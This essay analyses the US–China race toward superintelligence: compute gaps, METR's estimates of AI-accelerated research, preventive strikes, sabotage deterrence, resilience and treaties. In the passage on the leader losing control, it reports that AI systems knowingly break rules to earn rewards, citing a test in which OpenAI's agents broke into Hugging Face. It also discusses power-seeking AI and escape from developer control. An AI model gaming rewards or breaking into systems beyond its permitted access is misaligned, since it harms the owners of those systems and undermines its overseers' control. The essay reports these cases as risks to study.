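The United States has a much larger lead in computing power than in AI models. In November Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028. That would be only about 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, even if Colossus 2 did not grow.

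The gap in chip production is wider. AI chips need fast memory, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much of it available in 2026 as Huawei does. Nvidia also gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte of memory, so the total computing power of the chips it can make is roughly 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, which would still leave it about 100 times ahead. Software for Chinese chips is also less reliable, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* points out.

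Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips, so these ratios overstate the gap in available computing power. American policy could narrow that gap further. If the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

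A country so short of chips can be only months behind in hacking because a follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments. It also needs only enough chips to train one good model, while the leader's chips must serve hundreds of millions of customers as well. Hacking itself takes little computing. An attempt at a network like Zero Energy costs $168, so the price of one $3.5 million cruise missile would pay for about 20,000 attempts. A shortage of chips would limit a country's attacks much less than a shortage of missiles limited American strikes on Iran.

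Chips matter more in the race to build the next model. American companies have more of them, so they can try more ideas at once and train larger models. They may therefore keep building each new model first, even if China catches up within months. This advantage would matter far more if AI began to do most of the research, because each additional chip could then run another AI researcher.

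## Forecasts of a decisive lead from superintelligence, and plans to prevent it

A company whose AI did most of its research could use each new model to build the next one faster. Some forecasters think this could let a company with a lead of months dominate its rivals. To prevent this, others have proposed sabotaging AI projects before they get that far.

### How months could become decades

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series, that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive lead. He expects AI to become good enough to do AI research, and then to improve until its owner has billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientists. He thinks they could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade if they worked on weapons.

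Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

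The technological gap between two rivals is the leader's head start multiplied by the pace of progress. If both sides advance at the normal pace, a follower six months behind is missing six months of ordinary progress. At twice that pace it is missing a year, and at ten times, five years. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would produce the Gulf War's gap of 20 to 30 years.

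Six months would be too little time to build a new army, but Aschenbrenner says that a lead of mere months could still be decisive. He suggests that AI might go from about as good as people to far better in that time. The first superhuman systems might then shut down a rival's forces by hacking.

Such a jump is possible if progress feeds on itself. Suppose the pace doubles after each year's worth of ordinary progress. The first year's worth takes twelve months, the second six and the third three. In this example a rival follows the same path, six months behind:

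| Months since the leader started | Leader's progress (ordinary years) | Rival's progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 2.25 |
| 23.25 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |

By month 24 the leader would have made infinite progress, so something has to slow it down before then, such as a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take. Until that happens the gap in ability grows, but the rival reaches every level six months after the leader. Faster progress makes the leader much stronger during those six months but doesn't give it more time to use that strength.

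The Gulf War is also an imperfect model for domination, because Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years after the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait, even though he had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power too, for example by sending mouse-sized drones to sabotage its missiles or by building thousands of interceptors for each missile. The main reply to this argument is Fearon's list of countermeasures.

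In 2025, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, described a similar danger. They warned that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might be "as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the ...", in a passage Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Their recommendation differs from Aschenbrenner's, which is for the United States to win by a comfortable margin. They expect its rivals to use sabotage or force to stop it.

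### How fast AI research is speeding up

In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed what Anthropic had published about the risks of automated research. It found that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its sample size and question framing. METR then spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

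On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that test scores alone gave 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be advancing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

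| Pace compared with normal | Basis | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low end of METR's range for Anthropic | 8 months |
| 2 times | METR's best estimate | 1 year |
| 3 times | High end of METR's range | 18 months |
| 10 times | Aschenbrenner's century in a decade | 5 years |
| 40 to 60 times | Pace needed to match the Gulf War gap | 20 to 30 years |

METR's figures are for progress in AI, and weapons may advance more slowly. An extra year of AI progress is still valuable, since only about two months separated the model that failed on AISI's hardened network from the one that beat it. But a one-year lead is much smaller than a 20-year lead.

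METR saw no significant bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further. Anthropic removed most of METR's reasoning from the public version, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details might show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

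Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, yet the company's models were improving only twice as fast. People may be bad at estimating their own productivity, as METR had warned in May. Writing programs faster also does not produce more chips to test them on. An intelligence agency that relied on what engineers told one another could therefore badly overestimate a rival's progress.

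OpenAI's records appear to show a much larger acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for its latest models. METR calculated from these records that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

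METR's twofold estimate is a better guide to what a lead is worth than the sevenfold figure, because it measures what models can do. The sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI is advancing more than three times as fast as Anthropic. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2's loss was about the same as GPT-4's almost three years earlier. GPT-5.2 was much more capable, because OpenAI had spent those years improving later stages of training and teaching models to reason before answering. The recent fall in loss looks steep compared with that flat period. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

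### What could stop the leader

A better weapon design gives a military no advantage until the weapon has been built and people have been trained to use it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies and doubt that AI will quickly produce military dominance. In their view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and robots are not yet good enough to make these very quickly.

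Suppose a weapon takes two years to design and three to test, build and introduce. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the whole process still takes 3.2 years. A rival whose AI is six months behind would have equally good AI 2.7 years before the weapon is introduced, and could use that time to respond.

Aschenbrenner accepts that there will be delays, but he expects robots to build factories that make more robots. If every stage went ten times faster, the weapon would be ready in six months, just as the rival obtained the AI that had designed it. Hacking would avoid the manufacturing delay, since software needs no factory, but the leader would still have to gain a lasting advantage before the rival restored its systems.

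Spies could also shorten the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security. Experts generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would reliably stop a determined, well-funded state from stealing a model. Aschenbrenner also thinks theft is currently easy, and wants the United States to lock down its AI laboratories.

During very rapid progress, though, a stolen model would soon be out of date. In the example above, the leader makes a year of ordinary progress in the six weeks after month 21. To keep up, a rival that copied its model that month would have to improve the copy just as quickly or steal another one. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. One theft would probably not be enough, but a spy who could keep copying the latest model might eliminate the lead.

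A rival may also speed up on its own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29, so the leader would have to get far ahead, but following usually takes fewer resources than leading. The leader might still get far enough ahead if each model found much more efficient ways to train the next. They regard this as an open question, because such discoveries may become harder to make. OpenAI's falling loss suggests that Anthropic is not the only company speeding up.

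The leader might also fail to control its own AI. Developers reward a model's behavior, often without knowing the reasons for it, so the model may behave differently in a new situation. Rendall and colleagues say that AI systems already knowingly break rules to earn rewards, and cite a July 2026 test during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

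This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to dominate with AI. A system that could defeat every foreign army could presumably defeat its owner's army as well, as Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). Racing also leaves less time to make the system safe. If AI improves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next replaces it. In the last step of the example above, they would have about three weeks.

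Supporters of racing reply that AI can help with safety research too, and that a large lead gives the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner thinks a country could stop for six months if it had to with a lead of two years, but not with a lead of two months. He is probably right, but a leader can't be sure how far ahead it is.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but a photograph of a data centre gives only some idea of its computing power and doesn't show how good its models are. Even with internal test scores and interviews, METR could only narrow its estimate of Anthropic's pace to a range of 1.3 to 3. A foreign intelligence agency would usually have much less information.

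Tests become less precise as models approach the limit of what the tests can measure. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete programming tasks that take a person 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so METR had few harder ones with which to find its limit. Tests can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found no acceleration in one of them, perhaps because that test allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

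Pruet and colleagues point out that a model can do many tasks with a lot of computing power that it fails with little. A rival could test the public version of a model, see it fail at a task, and not realise that its owner could succeed by running it for longer.

Public releases can also mislead observers about the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only if one includes its unreleased models. The public models alone could instead suggest one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Even specialists such as Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, underestimated the pace. He had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

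Scientific research may also become harder to detect. Pruet and colleagues note that major advances used to need large investments and many people, which gave other countries some chance of noticing. AI in a data centre might make a discovery without attracting attention. American analysts missed the Soviet atomic bomb even though building it required mines, reactors and 30 tons of calcium a month.

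Steady improvement in AI can also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military traps, in which a move looks good until its consequences appear several decisions later. If spotting a trap requires looking eight steps ahead, a planner who can look only seven steps ahead will walk into it. A very small improvement in the leader's AI might therefore leave a previously equal rival helpless.

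### When a rival would attack early

Pruet and colleagues consider three possibilities: AI might improve gradually, improve abruptly, or become "spiky", with extraordinary abilities in only a few areas. They conclude that a country falling behind has little reason to attack if progress is gradual, since it has time to respond, but much more reason if waiting could leave it permanently powerless against the leader.

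A simple calculation extends this to spiky AI. Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and the likely consequences of attacking a rival's AI programme as a loss of 30. If it thinks an attack has a 50 percent chance of stopping the programme, it will attack only if success would prevent an expected loss of more than 60.

| Pattern of progress | Chance that the rival gains the ability | Loss if it does | Expected loss an attack would prevent | Attack? |
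|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 5% | 100 | 2.5 | No |
| Abrupt | 80% | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Confined to hacking | 80% | 20 | 8 | No |
| Confined to finding hidden nuclear weapons | 80% | 100 | 40 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but they show that spiky progress could be harmless or as dangerous as an abrupt jump, depending on the area. A rival may not know which case it faces. It would also have to attack before the AI was finished, when the evidence was still poor.

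Leaders' expectations of AI matter as much as its actual capabilities. A RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the first country to keep its advantage. The newsletter Import AI argues that explaining AI's potential to governments helps them prepare for it, but may also persuade one of them to start a war.

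There are good reasons to doubt that a government would attack a rival to stop its AI research. Rendall and colleagues think most policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a government might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

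Katzke and Futerman think a state might try a limited attack, perhaps with conventional weapons or hacking, and hope the victim would not respond with nuclear weapons. Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, has said US agencies should work out what intelligence would justify strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post report quoted in the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*.

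### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of attack will deter states from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence, because each would expect its rivals to wreck the project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed itself. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes methods ranging from cyberattacks on data centres to physical strikes on them and their power supplies.

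Mazarr, who works at RAND, doubts that the threat is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious point to attack, because he expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, at different times in different fields.

Anthropic's acceleration supports him on this. Its progress sped up around October 2025, and METR published its estimate more than a year later, after getting unusual access to the company's data. A rival that waited for evidence this good would be acting on outdated information, but acting sooner might mean bombing a project that was no threat.

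Cyberattacks are more practical than missiles, and a saboteur may be able to make a ruined training run look like an ordinary failure. Disguising the attack reduces the risk of retaliation but also weakens the deterrent, because a government cannot be deterred by attacks it doesn't notice.

Mazarr also objects that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. A second-strike capability gives neither side a reason to attack first, but MAIM requires both to be ready to do so. In a crisis, each would watch the other's laboratories for signs of a breakthrough and might attack because of a mistake.

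Root (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, using a mathematical model of the United States and China. In its simplest version, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each is better off sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The possibility of sudden new weapons makes this problem worse. The two countries may therefore sabotage each other unless someone finds a better plan.

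### Riding out a rival's lead

RAND's "Rideout" strategy is meant to make a rival's lead survivable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States protect its AI industry from disruption and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

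Mazarr's own proposal is similar but more detailed. A country could disperse and harden its data centres, improve its computer security, and train its essential services to keep working when some of their systems fail. He would add a formal promise not to attack the other side's AI programme, although he admits a promise alone would not persuade anyone.

In the earlier calculation, these measures can remove the rival's reason to attack in the abrupt case. If the leader hardens its data centres so that an attack has only a 20 percent chance of success, the expected loss that an attack would prevent drops from 40 to 16. If the rival instead makes itself resilient enough that it would lose 50 rather than 100 by falling behind, that figure drops from 40 to 20. Both results are less than the rival would lose by attacking.

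Resilience is the easiest of the three responses to start, because a country can build it without anyone's agreement. Most of it would also be useful against criminals and terrorists. RAND researchers have argued that a country which copes well with AI incidents could gain an advantage over its competitors if such incidents become common. Resilience is less likely than MAIM to provoke a war, though a rival might fear that better defences were preparation for an attack.

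The strategy works best if AI improves gradually, because a country can prepare for faster hackers and larger drone swarms once it has seen lesser versions of both. It cannot prepare in the same way for an invention nobody has thought of. Resilience also involves a compromise over where to put the computers, since one central site is easier to guard against spies but many smaller ones are harder to bomb.

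Rideout also would not end the race, so companies would still have a motive to train the next model before they understood the last one. Better computer security and backup systems would help if an AI escaped its developers' control, but they might not be enough against a superintelligence.

### Agreeing not to race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack or infiltrate the American project, and losing control of the AI would be catastrophic. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, which could end the democracy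 the race was supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman argue that the United States could avoid a high risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be nobody to race against. It might keep its superintelligence project secret, which would be very hard at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to be careful.

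The argument does not apply to someone who wants a lead in AI for ordinary reasons, such as economic growth or better conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and say a country can pursue a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence. The argument also depends on how much being the only one to race is worth compared with mutual restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give example scores to show how supporters of racing see the choice, and Katzke and Futerman give their own scores. The scores can be compared only within a column.

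| What happens | Score for a state, as racing's supporters see it | Score according to Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Its rival races alone | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the right-hand column, a state does better by racing only if its rival races, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/9.

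This small amount of trust is enough because racing alone scores only 2. If it scored 9, a state would need to think its rival at least 50 percent likely to hold back, and if it scored more than 10, no amount of trust would be enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it, which game theory cannot settle.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the same choice and find that countries tend to race when being first seems worth more than the added risk. But they assume that exactly one country will develop human-level AI, so countries in the model can choose only between going faster and going more carefully. The model therefore can't be used to study whether two countries might agree not to build superintelligence at all.

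Even a government that fears superintelligence might race to build it if it expects others to. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. The government considers these two outcomes equally disastrous, so it goes ahead. If inspections could reduce the chance of China building one to 5 percent, the government would do better to wait.

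Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about such inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and think other countries could detect it from its energy use, supply chains and researchers. In late 2026, it looks doubtful that the two would be easy to tell apart. Anthropic speeds up its research with successors of the models it sells to the public, and an inspector could not easily tell a data centre that serves customers from one whose AI is designing the next model. Very large training runs would be easier to find. OpenAI has suggested using pretraining loss as a shared measure for safety standards, but inspectors would need access to the models, and pretraining loss doesn't reflect improvements from later stages of training.

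Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because a country could gain too much by breaking it. Faster progress makes his objection stronger. A violation that inspectors missed for three months would be worth six months of ordinary progress if research moved at twice the normal pace, and two and a half years if it moved at ten times that pace. An agreement would therefore be easier to enforce if states made it before AI research accelerated much further.

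In September Amodei called for leading AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, did not. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so if the American government raced because it believed China was racing, it might start a race itself.

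How well each response would work depends on the pattern of progress:

| Response | If progress is gradual | If progress is abrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage | There is no clear moment to attack | An attack may come too late, or start a war |
| Resilience | Countries can adapt as threats appear | A new kind of weapon may overwhelm the defences |
| Verified agreement | States must decide which ordinary research to limit | A short violation could be decisive |

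Resilience and an agreement could support each other. If a country could survive a rival's brief lead, the rival would gain less by cheating, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But hiding data centres to protect them would make inspection impossible, so a country would do better to let inspectors find them and spend its money on making them hard to destroy. Sabotage would undermine an agreement, since few governments would show inspectors sites that a rival was threatening to attack.
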